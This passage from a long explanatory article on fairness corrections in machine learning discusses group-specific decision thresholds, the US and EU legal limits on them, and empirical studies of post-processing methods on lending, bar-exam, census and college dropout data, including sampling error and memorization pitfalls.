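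Lipton and colleagues build on Corbett-Davies and colleagues' theorem, and their results are consistent with the case for a single threshold. An institution that rejects parity as a goal can accept all of them. But the results do count against pursuing parity while claiming to ignore group membership. An institution that wants parity does better to use group membership openly, which also lets other people see how far apart the thresholds are and argue about whether the difference is justified.

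The same reasoning applies to neighborhoods. The tract is the relevant group if a lender aims to serve lower-income areas, but it is a proxy for race if the lender aims to close a racial gap. In that case, lower thresholds for lower-income tracts would help white residents of those tracts and would not help black applicants who live elsewhere.

### What the law allows

A lender in the United States almost certainly can't set thresholds by race or sex. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination on these and several other grounds, including religion, national origin and age. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau interprets the Act through rules called Regulation B. The commentary in its *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026) allows a statistically sound scoring system to use age, provided age doesn't count against elderly applicants. It doesn't allow such a system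 to use any of the other prohibited grounds.

For decades, Regulation B also recognized disparate-impact liability, which applies when a lender's neutral policy disproportionately harms a protected group without a legitimate justification. That gave lenders a reason to look for gaps and close them. In April 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14281 made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "to the maximum degree possible". A year later, the CFPB issued a final rule stating that the Act doesn't provide for disparate-impact liability. One of its reasons was that fear of liability might lead lenders to consider race or sex when designing policies. The rule took effect on July 21, 2026, according to NCLC, a consumer-law group that opposes it.

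The income of a census tract isn't one of the prohibited grounds. Meursault and colleagues left open whether tract-based thresholds were legal, and warned that their correlation with race could expose a lender to disparate-impact claims. The new rule removes that risk under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, but it still bars lenders from using neutral criteria as intentional proxies to advantage or disadvantage people because of a protected characteristic. A bank that lowers its threshold in lower-income tracts to serve those areas is therefore probably in a stronger legal position than one that does so to approve more black applicants. A group-blind model trained to equalize approval rates between races might also be challenged for using intentional proxies.

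Meursault and colleagues suggested special purpose credit programs as a possible legal route. These programs let lenders favor people who would otherwise struggle to get credit. For-profit lenders can no longer use race, color, national origin or sex to decide who qualifies. The CFPB is also withdrawing its 2020 guidance on setting up the programs, according to Law360's *CFPB Scraps 'Outdated' Credit Access Program Guidelines*.

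Mortgage lenders can still face disparate-impact claims under other laws. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act permits them. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending (Smith, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*, 2026). The Mortgage Bankers Association is challenging New Jersey's disparate-impact rule in federal court, arguing that the state is forcing lenders toward race-conscious choices (Romero, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*, 2026). The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued over the CFPB's own rule on October 29, 2026 (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026).

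Since 1991, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act has forbidden employers to adjust scores on employment-related tests, or to use different cut-offs, on the basis of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. If a court regards a hiring model's score as the result of such a test, an employer can't apply separate thresholds to it based on any of these characteristics.

Article 10(5) of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. High-risk systems include most credit scoring of individuals. Providers must have no adequate alternative, such as synthetic or anonymized data, and must delete the sensitive data once they have corrected the bias. These conditions are easier to meet for a provider testing a model than for a lender that needs to know every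 new applicant's ethnicity. The original article also covers only providers, though the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to extend the permission to organizations that use their systems. Even with permission to process the data, a lender can use different thresholds only if European and national discrimination law allows it.

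## One correction tested on eight datasets

Most tests of separate thresholds use one dataset or a few that researchers have often used before. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tests ThresholdOptimizer, Fairlearn's tool for setting group thresholds, in eight evaluations covering criminal justice, income, bar exams, two kinds of lending, health care and education. The tool narrowed most of the large gaps and widened most of the small ones, but several of the failures came from how Narla fitted the thresholds and measured the gaps.

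### Which gaps narrowed

Narla trained logistic regression, boosted tree and random forest models with default settings. A random forest averages the predictions of many decision trees, each grown on a different random sample of the records. Narla left random forests out of the correction stage for three of the eight datasets, which left 21 pairs of model and dataset.

The table shows the demographic parity gap, the largest difference in positive rates between any two groups, before and after the correction.

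| Prediction | Groups | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | Race | 0.545 → 0.714 | 0.568 → 0.714 | 0.857 → 0.571 |
| Income (census) | Race | 0.301 → 0.348 | 0.290 → 0.193 | 0.302 → 0.373 |
| Passing the bar exam | Race | 0.329 → 0.011 | not tested | 0.351 → 0.030 |
| Passing the bar exam, second version | Race | 0.329 → 0.010 | 0.336 → 0.012 | 0.342 → 0.014 |
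| Results in mathematics | Sex | 0.212 → 0.010 | 0.235 → 0.363 | 0.237 → 0.215 |
| Use of medical services | Race | 0.069 → 0.013 | 0.089 → 0.253 | 0.092 → 0.013 |
| Default on Lending Club loans | Income band | 0.018 → 0.019 | not tested | 0.024 → 0.018 |
| Default on farm business loans | Business type | 0.005 → 0.016 | not tested | 0.009 → 0.031 |

The correction narrowed the gap in nine of the fourteen pairs that started with a gap above 0.2, and widened it in three of the four that started below 0.05. Based on these results, Narla proposes a rule of thumb of measuring the gap first and expecting the correction to help if the gap is above 0.2 and to harm if it is below 0.05.

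The two bar-exam evaluations use the same 18,692 records because the intended source for one of them was unavailable. They differ only in how Narla prepared the data and which models the correction was applied to. If only one of the two evaluations is counted, the total changes from nine successes in 14 to either six in 11 or seven in 12, depending on which one is kept.

Mixed results are common in this field. *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) compared 17 methods of all kinds on eight tasks. The methods improved fairness in 46% of scenarios and worsened both fairness and predictive performance in 25%.

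### Gaps that depend on a few people

Four of the five failures among the large gaps were in the COMPAS and census data. The COMPAS test set had 1,235 defendants, of whom seven were Asian and one was Native American. The positive rate for a group of one can only be 0% or 100%, so that group was almost certain to have the highest or lowest rate, which are the two rates that define the gap.

In the table, for example, the corrected COMPAS gaps of 0.714 and 0.571 are five sevenths and four sevenths, and the boosted trees' starting gap of 0.857 is six sevenths. All three are almost certainly differences between the one Native American defendant and the seven Asian defendants. Lotteries make such figures even less stable. Identical runs gave different results until Narla made the tool use the same random numbers each time.

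The census test set had 20,000 people, but its two smallest groups had five and 25. Narla dropped every group with fewer than 30 test records, which removed eight defendants and the 30 people in those two census groups. With those groups removed, the correction narrowed the gap for all six models.

| Groups of at least 30 | Logistic regression | Random forest | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending (COMPAS) | 0.385 → 0.187 | 0.202 → 0.163 | 0.361 → 0.200 |
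| Income (census) | 0.301 → 0.114 | 0.276 → 0.177 | 0.302 → 0.078 |

This raises the count from nine of 14 to 13 of 14. But only one of the six corrected gaps is below 0.1, the level Narla treats as broadly acceptable. The other five models improved but remained far from parity.

A minimum of 30 still leaves a lot of sampling error. A true rate of p, measured on n people, has a standard error of √(p(1 − p)/n). For a true positive rate of 80% measured on 30 people, this is about 7 percentage points, so the real rate could easily be anywhere from 66% to 94%. The difference between two such groups has a standard error of about 10 points. Reducing one group's standard error to 1 point would take 1,600 people who have the outcome.

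*Same Model, Different People* (2026) sets a stricter minimum of 100 test records per group and, for error rates, also requires 30 people with the outcome and 30 without. Even so, sampling error left 17 of 60 pass-or-fail fairness verdicts unsettled. Six of those 17 changed when the same model ran with different numerical settings, such as lower precision, but none of the other 43 did.

A gap between the highest and lowest groups also tends to be too large. If every group has the same true rate, chance will still put one at the top and another at the bottom, and the more small groups there are, the further apart these will be. Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, showed that this affects all the common summaries of differences between groups. They recommend using the variance of the groups' rates and subtracting the part that sampling error explains:

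corrected variance = observed variance − average of p(1 − p)/n over the groups.

Researchers usually estimate the margin of error for such a figure by resampling the data many times. Resampling adds sampling error of its own, so they subtracted that too. They then tested the method on a model that predicts income from 1994 census data. True positive rates seemed to differ clearly between races and between age groups before the correction, but after it the researchers could not rule out that the rates were equal.

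Dropping small groups also means that nobody checks how the model treats them. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates how large a group must be for any result to count as evidence of unfair treatment. If a model refuses 90% of people overall, the group needs at least 35 members, all of them refused, because 35 refusals in a row would happen by chance about 2.5% of the time. In a simulation in *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), a test detected a real gap of 15 points in about 9% of runs when the group had five members and about 95% when it had 120. The paper recommends recording such small groups as unresolved, then collecting more data or pooling them with similar groups.

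### Thresholds fitted on memorized records

The fifth failure was with the random forest that predicted students' results in mathematics. Its gap grew from 0.235 to 0.363. Narla had fitted the thresholds on the same records that trained the model, as Fairlearn's examples do. The forest classified all of those records correctly, but on new students no model was right more than 66% of the time.

Scores on training records overstate the model's accuracy because the model was trained on those records' outcomes. In a random forest, each tree learns from a sample containing about 63% of the training records and, by default, splits them until each branch holds only one outcome. The trees trained on a student's record therefore reproduce that student's result. Suppose a student's features suggest a 60% chance of passing. If the student is in the training data, the forest gives a score of about 0.85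 if they passed (0.63 + 0.37 × 0.6) and about 0.22 if they failed (0.37 × 0.6). A new student with the same features gets 0.6.

Thresholds that suit the first kind of score can be badly wrong for the second. Suppose 60 of 100 training students passed in group A and 40 of 100 in group B, and every student's features suggest a 30% to 70% chance of passing. The training scores then form two clusters, from 0.74 to 0.89 for students who passed and from 0.11 to 0.26 for those who failed. To accept 50 students from each group, the tool must put A's threshold inside the upper cluster and B's inside the lower one. This gives perfect parity on the training records, but new students all score between 0.3 and 0.7, so the same thresholds reject everyone in A and accept everyone in B.

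Narla repeated the test with a quarter of the training records set aside for fitting thresholds. The student forest's gap fell from 0.235 to 0.007. The gap also fell for the forest that predicted use of medical services, from 0.086 to 0.037, although it had nearly tripled under the first design. For logistic regression and boosted trees, which memorize less, setting records aside made the improvements smaller, probably because it left fewer records for training and for fitting thresholds.

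The figure of 0.007 is partly due to luck, because the mathematics data cover only 395 students. If Narla tested on a fifth of them, the share used for COMPAS and the census, there were about 40 test students of each sex, and changing the decision for one student would move the gap by about 0.025. The boosted trees' improvement from 0.237 to 0.215, one of the original nine successes, is about the size of one such change.

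Memorization is an even bigger problem for equalized odds. As with training-time methods, a model that makes no mistakes on the training records has no gap in error rates to correct. This may explain why, in the second version of the bar-exam data, the equalized-odds correction reduced the gap from 0.543 to 0.061 for logistic regression and from 0.518 to 0.016 for boosted trees, but only from 0.524 to 0.472 for the random forest. Narla did not repeat this test with held-out records. The demographic parity correction worked well on the same forest, so memorization does not always spoil the thresholds.

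By default, Fairlearn's tool trains the base model and fits the thresholds on the same data. Its "prefit" setting lets users supply an already trained model and fit the thresholds on other records. Delaney and colleagues' toolkit has users supply separate validation data from the start. An institution that bought its model can fit the thresholds on its own records, provided the vendor did not train on them. *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) found a similar problem in neural networks trained to be fair. They were less fair on new data, especially when they had few training records.

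### Parity with ten times as many predicted defaults

On the Lending Club data, the correction improved the parity figure but made the decisions worse for everyone. Before the correction, the boosted trees predicted default for under 4% of borrowers in every income band. They predicted it 2.8 times as often for borrowers in the lowest quarter of incomes as for those in the highest, although the low-income borrowers defaulted only 1.4 times as often. The correction brought the ratio of predicted default rates to 0.97, close to parity.

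It reached that ratio by predicting default for about 40% of borrowers in every band. Only 20% of borrowers defaulted, so at least half of those it flagged repaid. If a lender refused everyone the model flagged, low-income borrowers would be turned away at least ten times as often as before. Predicted defaults on the farm loans also rose, from about 2% to between 16% and 19% for every type of business, although only 5% of the loans defaulted.

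The parity requirement may have had little to do with this rise. Narla's uncorrected models used the default threshold of 0.5, while the corrected ones used whichever thresholds gave the best balanced accuracy under the constraint. Balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of defaulters whom the model flags and the share of repayers whom it does not. It gives a rare outcome as much total weight as a common one. If a share π of borrowers default, flagging someone with a calibrated score s improves balanced accuracy when

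s/π > (1 − s)/(1 − π), which simplifies to s > π.

The best single threshold is therefore the base rate, which is 0.2 for the Lending Club loans and 0.05 for the farm loans. Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.2 would flag many more borrowers even without a fairness requirement.

Narla acknowledges that the comparison mixes the two changes. The study did not include the test needed to separate them, which would maximize balanced accuracy without requiring parity. The same problem affects the study's figures for lost accuracy, such as the 16 points that boosted trees lost on the second version of the bar-exam data. A lender using the tool should choose an objective that reflects the cost of its own mistakes.

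### Whether the rule of thumb survives

The two checks strengthen the case for the rule on large gaps. With small groups removed, the correction narrowed 13 of the 14 large gaps, and with held-out thresholds it narrowed the remaining one. But the checks weaken the case for a cut-off at 0.2. The three models of medical use all started with gaps below 0.1, and all three improved with held-out thresholds. Narla applied each check to only two datasets, and no model went through both.

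The lower half is much weaker, because neither check covered the four pairs that started below 0.05. All four are lending models that rarely predicted default. A model that flags under 4% of every group can't have a gap above 0.04, however unequally it treats the groups. By ratio, the boosted trees were far from parity on both kinds of loan. They flagged low-income borrowers 2.8 times as often as high-income ones, and partnerships 0.65 times as often as corporations.

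Some of the changes are also too small to mean much. Logistic regression on the Lending Club data counts as a failure because its gap rose from 0.018 to 0.019. If the test set had 5,000 borrowers in each income band, a rule with a true flag rate of 40% in every band would still show an average gap of 0.014 by chance. At a true flag rate of 3%, the average gap would be 0.005. Flagging more people therefore makes the measured gap larger even if the true gap is zero. The boosted trees' gap on the farm loans rose from 0.009 to 0.031, which is better evidence of harm, but that dataset has only 15,845 records in total.

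Other results are consistent with Narla's. On credit card records, the equalized-odds correction worsened all three models, which had started with gaps between 0.011 and 0.018. Biswas and Rajan (2020), in *Do the Machine Learning Models on a Crowd Sourced Platform Exhibit Bias?*, tested seven fairness methods on 40 models that users had posted on Kaggle, a data-science website. Post-processing worked best on the five most biased models. All three post-processing methods increased the bias of the five least biased models. Four of those five used a German credit dataset with only 1,000 records, so sampling error may have contributed there too.

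Sampling error is a simpler explanation that fits all of these results. An institution fits thresholds on a sample, so the correction replaces the starting gap with one about as large as the sampling error. It therefore usually shrinks gaps larger than the sampling error and widens smaller ones. The dividing line depends on how many people are in each group. With 30 people per group, a gap of ten points may be too small to correct reliably, while with 100,000 per group, a gap of one point may be worth correcting. An institution should compare its gap with the sampling error in its own data rather than with 0.05 or 0.2.

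Narla worked alone but published the code, so others can repeat the tests. The study also tested an alarm meant to signal when parity fades after deployment, using a simulated shift that moved each model 60% of the way back to its starting gap. The simulation shows how the alarm behaves, but not how long parity lasts in practice.

### How much data threshold fitting needs

Li, Zou and Zhang (2022), in *FaiREE*, derived a minimum sample size that holds for any score and any population. To keep the gap in true positive rates below α with probability 1 − δ, each of two groups needs at least

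n = log(δ/2) / log(1 − α)

people who have the outcome. For a gap of ten points and 95% confidence, that is 36 people per group. Equalized odds needs 42 people with the outcome and 42 without it in each group. Demographic parity needs only 36 members of each group, whatever their outcomes.

These numbers are lower than an institution will need in practice. The formula guarantees only that some pair of thresholds qualifies. With so few people, the only such pair may accept almost nobody, since two rates near zero are always close together. The last column below, calculated from the standard error, gives the approximate number needed when the thresholds accept 80% of the people with the outcome in each group.

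| Largest gap allowed | Minimum per group | Needed at a true positive rate of 80% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 120 |
| 5 points | 72 | 490 |
| 1 point | 368 | 12,300 |

Li and colleagues also tested several corrections on artificial data with 1,000 records, repeating each test many times. The third column gives the gap in true positive rates that each method exceeded in 5% of runs.

| Method | Average gap | Exceeded in 5% of runs | Accuracy |
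|---|---|---|---|
| Random flipping for equalized odds | 0.06 | 0.15 | 47% |
| Correction that preserves calibration | 0.13 | 0.31 | 61% |
| Reject option | 0.26 | 0.50 | 64% |
| FairBayes (group thresholds), allowing 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.27 | 66% |
| FaiREE, allowing 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 62% |

FaiREE met its fairness guarantee because it considers only thresholds that are unlikely to produce a gap above the allowed limit, then picks the most accurate of them. This restriction made it about four points less accurate than FairBayes, which had the same limit but often exceeded it.

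The amount of data needed depends on the rarest combination of group and outcome. Woodworth and colleagues proved that the sample needed for equalized odds grows in proportion to 1/(α²P), where α is the allowed gap and P is that combination's share of the population. If creditworthy members of a minority make up 2% of a lender's applicants, the lender needs about 6,000 applicants with known outcomes to find 120 of them. Halving the allowed gap would quadruple that number.

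Demographic parity is easier to fit because the method of Xian and colleagues doesn't use outcomes. A lender can fit the correction on last month's applicants without waiting to see who defaults. The base model also wasn't trained on those applicants, so it can't have memorized them.

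## A college's early-warning system: six corrections to an outside model

Colleges buy dropout-prediction software to decide which new students advisers should contact early. McConvey and colleagues tested what a college can do when the software treats groups unequally and the vendor controls the model. They fitted corrections on tens of thousands of records and tested them on as many more, so sampling error explains little of what went wrong outside one tiny group. Most of it came from how they set up the corrections.

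### The replica and its gaps

The researchers studied 168,550 first-semester students in a public Ontario college's records from 2008 to 2023. The college's early-warning system came from a commercial platform that automatically chose a tree-based model, and staff could not change that choice. The researchers could not experiment on this system, so they built a replica using boosted trees and 46 facts known at enrollment, such as high school grades, program, age and gender. They trained the replica on half of the records and then treated it as closed. They used a quarter of the records to calibrate its scores and configure the corrections, and the remaining 42,138 for the final test.

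The replica predicts whether a student will finish the program in the time allowed. After calibration its AUC was 0.863, so given one student who finished in time and one who did not, it ranked the first higher about 86% of the time.

A positive decision here is a prediction of success, which keeps the student off the advisers' list. A false positive is a struggling student whom no adviser contacts. A false negative is a student who would have finished anyway but takes up an adviser's time, and who may feel that the college has given up on them.

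This coding affects what each fairness criterion requires. Under equal opportunity, successful students in every group must be equally likely to be flagged needlessly. The college doesn't have to find struggling students equally often in every group, which would require equal false positive rates. If the researchers had coded a flag as the positive decision, equal opportunity would have required the college to find struggling students equally often instead.

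The table shows the calibrated replica's decisions before any correction. The share who finished follows from the other three rates.

| Group | Students tested | Finished | Predicted to succeed | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 24,400 | 66% | 76% | 92% | 44% |
| International | 17,738 | 84% | 92% | 98% | 56% |
| Women | 20,830 | 78% | 88% | 97% | 56% |
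| Men | 21,266 | 69% | 77% | 93% | 41% |
| Gender unknown | 42 | 43% | 45% | 67% | 29% |

The replica misses a larger share of the struggling students in groups whose members finish more often. As with the loan applicants, a group that succeeds more often has higher scores overall, so more of its members clear a common threshold, including some who will drop out.

Calibration even widened the gap in how often the replica missed struggling students. The share missed rose from 37% to 44% for domestic students and from 41% to 56% for international students. This probably happened because the researchers had balanced the training data by adding artificial records of unsuccessful students, which made the raw scores too low. Calibration raised the scores, especially for international students, while the threshold stayed at about 0.5.

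### Closing the gender gap by emptying the list

The most harmful correction came from Chen, Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Post-hoc Bias Scoring Is Optimal for Fair Classification*. Their method gives every decision a bias score, which is how much reversing the decision would narrow the gap between two groups, divided by the model's confidence in the decision. If a decision has probability p of being right, the confidence is 2p − 1, which is also the expected number of errors added by reversing it. For equal opportunity, the method reverses the decisions whose bias scores pass a cut-off, which narrows the gap most for each added error. It estimates each person's group from their features, so it can work without recorded groups. Chen and colleagues show that when the group is known, the rule becomes a separate threshold for each group.

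McConvey and colleagues required true positive rates within five percentage points of each other and accuracy of at least 70%. For gender, the method met both conditions. The true positive rate rose to 99.8% for women and 99.5% for men, and accuracy fell from 84% to 79%. But the false positive rate rose from 56.1% to 83.7% for women and from 40.6% to 73.4% for men.

The published rates imply that the advisers' list shrank from about 7,450 of the test students to about 2,600. Before the correction, the list included 53% of the students who would not finish, and afterwards it included 22%. Of the 4,842 students the method removed from the list, about 3,400 did not finish.

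The gap between women and men was only 3.5 points before the correction, which was within the limit. When the researchers applied the same limit to age, where no gap exceeded five points, the method changed nothing. Students of unknown gender, the third category, had a true positive rate of 67% and almost certainly caused the gender gap that exceeded the limit. The method therefore probably changed thousands of decisions because of a gap that depended on a few dozen people.

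The researchers made this worse when they adapted the method. Chen and colleagues estimate a person's group from all the features, but McConvey and colleagues estimated it from the score alone. Two students with the same score therefore always get the same decision, whatever their gender, and the correction acts much like a lower threshold for everybody. When groups have different scores, a common threshold can bring their true positive rates together by predicting success for nearly everyone or nearly no one. For gender, the method predicted success for nearly everyone. For domestic and international students, it predicted that nobody would succeed, until the researchers relaxed the strict limit to ten points.

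Separate thresholds could have narrowed the gap between women and men with much smaller drawbacks. None of the six corrections used the approach Hardt and colleagues proposed, which directly fits thresholds to equalize true positive rates. But another of the study's tests in effect gave women a threshold of 0.6, which produced a true positive rate of 94.1% and a false positive rate of 49.6% for them. If men had kept a threshold of 0.5, the gap in true positive rates would have been one percentage point, and the college would have missed fewer struggling women than before. The list would have grown from 17.7% of students to 19.3%.

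### Favoring the smaller group

The reject option relabels people close to the threshold in favor of the disadvantaged group, and the user must decide which group that is. McConvey and colleagues let the program pick the smallest group. There were fewer international students than domestic students, so the program treated international students as disadvantaged, even though the replica already predicted success for them much more often.

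The correction relabeled scores between 0.4 and 0.6, in effect setting a threshold of 0.4 for international students and 0.6 for domestic ones. The gap in positive rates grew from 16 points to 21. The researchers then reran it, naming the group with the lower positive rate as disadvantaged. That swapped the two thresholds and cut the gap to about nine points.

| Correction | Domestic: true positive rate | False positive rate | International: true positive rate | False positive rate |
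|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.1% | 43.8% | 98.1% | 56.3% |
| Reject option, favoring the smaller group | 88.3% | 38.4% | 98.3% | 58.2% |
| Reject option, favoring the group with the lower positive rate | 94.8% | 49.9% | 95.7% | 46.2% |
| Bias Mitigation, favoring the smaller group | 92.1% | 43.8% | 99.0% | 77.3% |

With the thresholds the right way round, the gap in true positive rates fell from six points to one, and the gap in false positive rates fell from 12.5 points to under four. Accuracy fell by less than half a point, and the list became slightly shorter. This was a good correction by the usual criteria, but the researchers give it little credit because it hid more struggling domestic students from advisers. The rates imply that about 510 such students came off the list, while about 280 struggling international students were added.

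The rule about size did not come from Kamiran and colleagues, who invented the method. In their tests, the disadvantaged group was a narrow majority in three of the four datasets. AIF360, an open-source fairness toolkit that includes the reject option, requires users to name the privileged and unprivileged groups. A college using the toolkit could still name the wrong group, but it would have to make the choice knowingly.

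Making that choice is harder than checking which group has the lower positive rate. Domestic students had more needless flags, while struggling international students were more likely to get no help, and a college has to decide which problem matters more. If it wants to find struggling students equally often in both groups, it could raise the international threshold to 0.6 and leave the domestic one at 0.5. It would then miss 46% of struggling international students and 44% of struggling domestic students, with 19% of all students on the list.

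Another of the six corrections, which McConvey and colleagues call Bias Mitigation, also favored international students. It comes from *Bias Mitigation Post-processing for Individual and Group Fairness* (Lohia, Natesan Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2018). To find people whose decisions depend on their group, the method runs the model twice for members of the disadvantaged group, once with their real group and once with the group changed. Those whose scores would rise the most get the decision they would have had in the other group. Lohia and colleagues limit the number of changes by aiming for a ratio between 0.8 and 1.25 in the groups' positive rates. Since each query to the model may cost money, they train a second model to recognize the people whose decisions should change.

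McConvey and colleagues assumed that the vendor would not allow such queries, so they trained a logistic regression on the college's records and queried that instead. This simple stand-in may respond to a change of group quite differently from the vendor's model, so its outputs are weak evidence of how the vendor's model treats any student. The adapted method changed 706 decisions, all for international students and all to predicted success, but roughly 580 of those students did not finish.

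When the researchers named domestic students as the disadvantaged group, the method changed nothing. They conclude that the correction assumes that the disadvantaged group is a minority. The formula in their appendix suggests another explanation, because it subtracts in the opposite order from Lohia and colleagues' formula. Their formula selects students whose predicted chance of success would fall if their group changed. International students finish more often, so relabeling a domestic student as international would probably raise the prediction, and the reversed formula would not select that student. If so, the failure comes from this version of the method, not the original.

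### What advisers can handle

Advisers' time limits how many students a college can help. Before correction, the replica flagged between 8% and 25% of students in the main groups, which McConvey and colleagues consider realistic for the college. In their example of a college with 15 advisers and 3,000 new students, the replica's overall flagging rate of 17.7% would give each adviser about 35 students to contact in the first weeks of term.

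One correction would have raised that to about 100. The researchers adapted it from group-balanced conformal prediction, a method for making statements of uncertainty equally reliable in every group. They kept the method's separate cut-off for each group but set it so that the system would predict success for half of that group. The true positive rate fell from 98% to 50% for international students and from 97% to 59% for women. The correction missed only 9% of struggling international students and 16% of struggling domestic students, but it did so by flagging half the college, which is too many students for advisers to use the list to decide whom to see first.

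The 50% target caused most of this loss. Demographic parity is possible at any shared positive rate, and a rate of 82% would have kept the list at its original length. Even if every international student added to the list would have finished, the true positive rate for international students would still be at least 87%.

Parity at 82% would still be a doubtful use of advisers' time. The rule would flag 18% of each group, although about 34% of domestic students do not finish, compared with 16% of international students. It would move advice away from the group with the higher dropout rate. The college might have a reason to do that, for example if international students had fewer other sources of support, but parity alone is not a sufficient reason.

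An institution can account for its capacity from the start when it designs a correction. In their hospital study, Mackin and colleagues accepted a correction only if it changed the number of alerts by less than 20%. At the college, that limit would have ruled out the 50% target, which nearly tripled the number of flags, and the gender correction that cut it by about two thirds. It would have allowed the thresholds of 0.6 for women and 0.5 for men.

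Capacity also limits what parity can achieve. Unless a college hires more advisers, the length of its list is fixed, so adding students from one group means dropping students from another. McConvey and colleagues cite research suggesting that where resources are scarce, adding capacity can do more good than improving the choice of whom to help.

### The 42 students of unknown gender

The college's data grouped non-binary students, students who chose "other" or declined to answer, and students with missing records into one category. Of the 154 students in this category, 42 were in the test data. The rates imply that 18 of the 42 finished and 24 did not. The replica correctly predicted that 12 of the 18 would finish, and the 95% confidence interval for the true positive rate ran from 43% to 88%.

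Three of the corrections raised that rate to 72% by recognizing one more student. The reject option, for example, removed the flag from one successful student, but also from three struggling students. These changes are far too small to show whether a correction works. Another correction fitted a separate model to each group's scores, but its program predicted failure for everyone in any group with fewer than 20 records, so it would have flagged every member of a group less than half the size of this one.

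McConvey and colleagues point out that this group did worst under every method that left the replica's pattern of errors roughly intact. They take this persistent gap as a sign that correcting one attribute at a time cannot help such students. But the methods all used the same scores and the same 42 people, and some changed none of the group's decisions, so finding the gap under several of them adds little evidence. The group's true positive rate was probably lower than that of women and men, but the group is too small to show whether better thresholds would have helped.

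### Fairness theatre

McConvey and colleagues use "fairness theatre" to describe corrections that make the figures on a college's dashboard converge while the errors affecting students stay the same or get worse. The gender correction fits this description well. An auditor who looked only at the gap in true positive rates would have approved a system that had stopped flagging most of the struggling students. The correction had this effect even though the replica was fairly accurate and its scores were calibrated.

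They blame how colleges buy software, saying that the vendor keeps the knowledge a college would need to notice or override a misdirected correction. Their own results are evidence against part of this explanation. They needed only the scores, group labels and recorded outcomes to discover that the reject option favored the wrong group, and they assume the college has all three. A college could make the same comparison before using a correction, and count how many students the correction would add to or remove from the list. A college that had built its own model could also have chosen the smallest group or a target of 50%.

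A college that buys the model can't add features, retrain it or change what it predicts. The outcome counts students who transfer to another college as failures, along with those who run out of money and those who fail every course. Some students may have finished only because an adviser helped them, and the records don't show who got help. An adviser also can't necessarily help a student who is likely to leave. Adjusting the thresholds doesn't fix these problems, because the model still predicts the same outcome.

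The replica limits the conclusions too. The researchers had no figures on the real system's scores or flag rates, so they could not check whether the replica resembles it. They don't expect the replica's exact error rates to carry over to other systems. They also implemented all six corrections themselves and changed several substantially. GetFair, for example, originally tunes the model, but their version searches for one common threshold. They dropped a seventh method because it handles only two groups and would have needed months of computing time to compare domestic with international students.

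The study is therefore better evidence that a careless setup can ruin a correction than that corrections to purchased models fail in general. The researchers also split the students at random, so the test students resembled those used to configure the corrections. A real college applies its thresholds to later classes, whose makeup can differ. The number of international students at Ontario's colleges grew sixfold between 2009 and 2019, and in 2024 Canada capped visas for international students.

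## Thresholds tuned in one state and used in another

Institutions often fit thresholds in one place or year and use them in another. A bank may keep its thresholds when it expands into a new state, or a hospital may adopt another hospital's. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) tested how such moves affect parity, using the census survey that later supplied most of Cruz and Hardt's data. Corrected models could lose parity in another state but kept it in later years.

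### Income predictions across states and years

More than 300 papers on fairness had relied on a single extract from a 1994 census survey. Ding and colleagues offered a replacement with a separate dataset for each state and Puerto Rico in each year from 2014 to 2018. In their main test, boosted trees predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 from ten facts such as age, education and occupation.

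They trained the model on one state's records and adjusted its thresholds by race to achieve demographic parity in that state. They then tested the model with and without the adjustment on other people from that state and on people from the other 49 states. They ran the same test with thresholds fitted for equal opportunity, and repeated the demographic parity test on four other tasks, such as predicting employment.

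Accuracy and the gaps between races varied widely from state to state, with or without the correction, and could change in either direction. The uncorrected model started with a large gap that could shrink in another state, whereas the corrected model started close to parity, so any large change in its gap moved it away from parity. Some of the variation was probably sampling error. In a state with 100 black people in the test data, a positive rate of 30% has a standard error of about 4.6 percentage points.

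Inaccurate scores probably don't explain the rest. Ding and colleagues, like Cruz and Hardt, believe that tree models are close to the best possible on these datasets. If so, a better model would have done little to stop thresholds from failing in other states.

They also compared a single national model, corrected once, with separate models corrected state by state. The gap in the table is the national positive rate for white people minus the national rate for black people.

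| Income data | Accuracy | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| National model, uncorrected | 81.7% | 17.7 points |
| National model, corrected | 79.2% | 0.3 points |
| State models, uncorrected | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
| State models, corrected | 80.2% | −0.6 points |

Correcting state by state gave higher accuracy, but the state models were already more accurate before the correction. Parity lowered accuracy by about 2.5 points in both cases. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from training a model for each state, which an institution with a fixed base model can't do.

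Local thresholds have a different advantage for such an institution because they equalize positive rates within each state. A national correction equalizes only the national rates, so white people could still have the higher positive rate in one state and black people in another. Local thresholds don't guarantee exact parity nationally, however. If black people are more likely than white people to live in states where the shared positive rate is high, their national rate will be higher too, which may explain the gap of −0.6 points.

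For the test over time, Ding and colleagues trained and corrected a model on national data from 2014 and applied it to each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly. The gaps in positive rates and true positive rates hardly changed, with or without the correction.

That is encouraging for institutions that keep their thresholds for a few years, but the test covered only four years of steady economic growth. National figures can also hide changes within states. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) trained income models on individual states' 2014 data from the same survey. A model reused in the same state in 2018 could be both less accurate and further from parity between women and men.

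### From California to eleven other states

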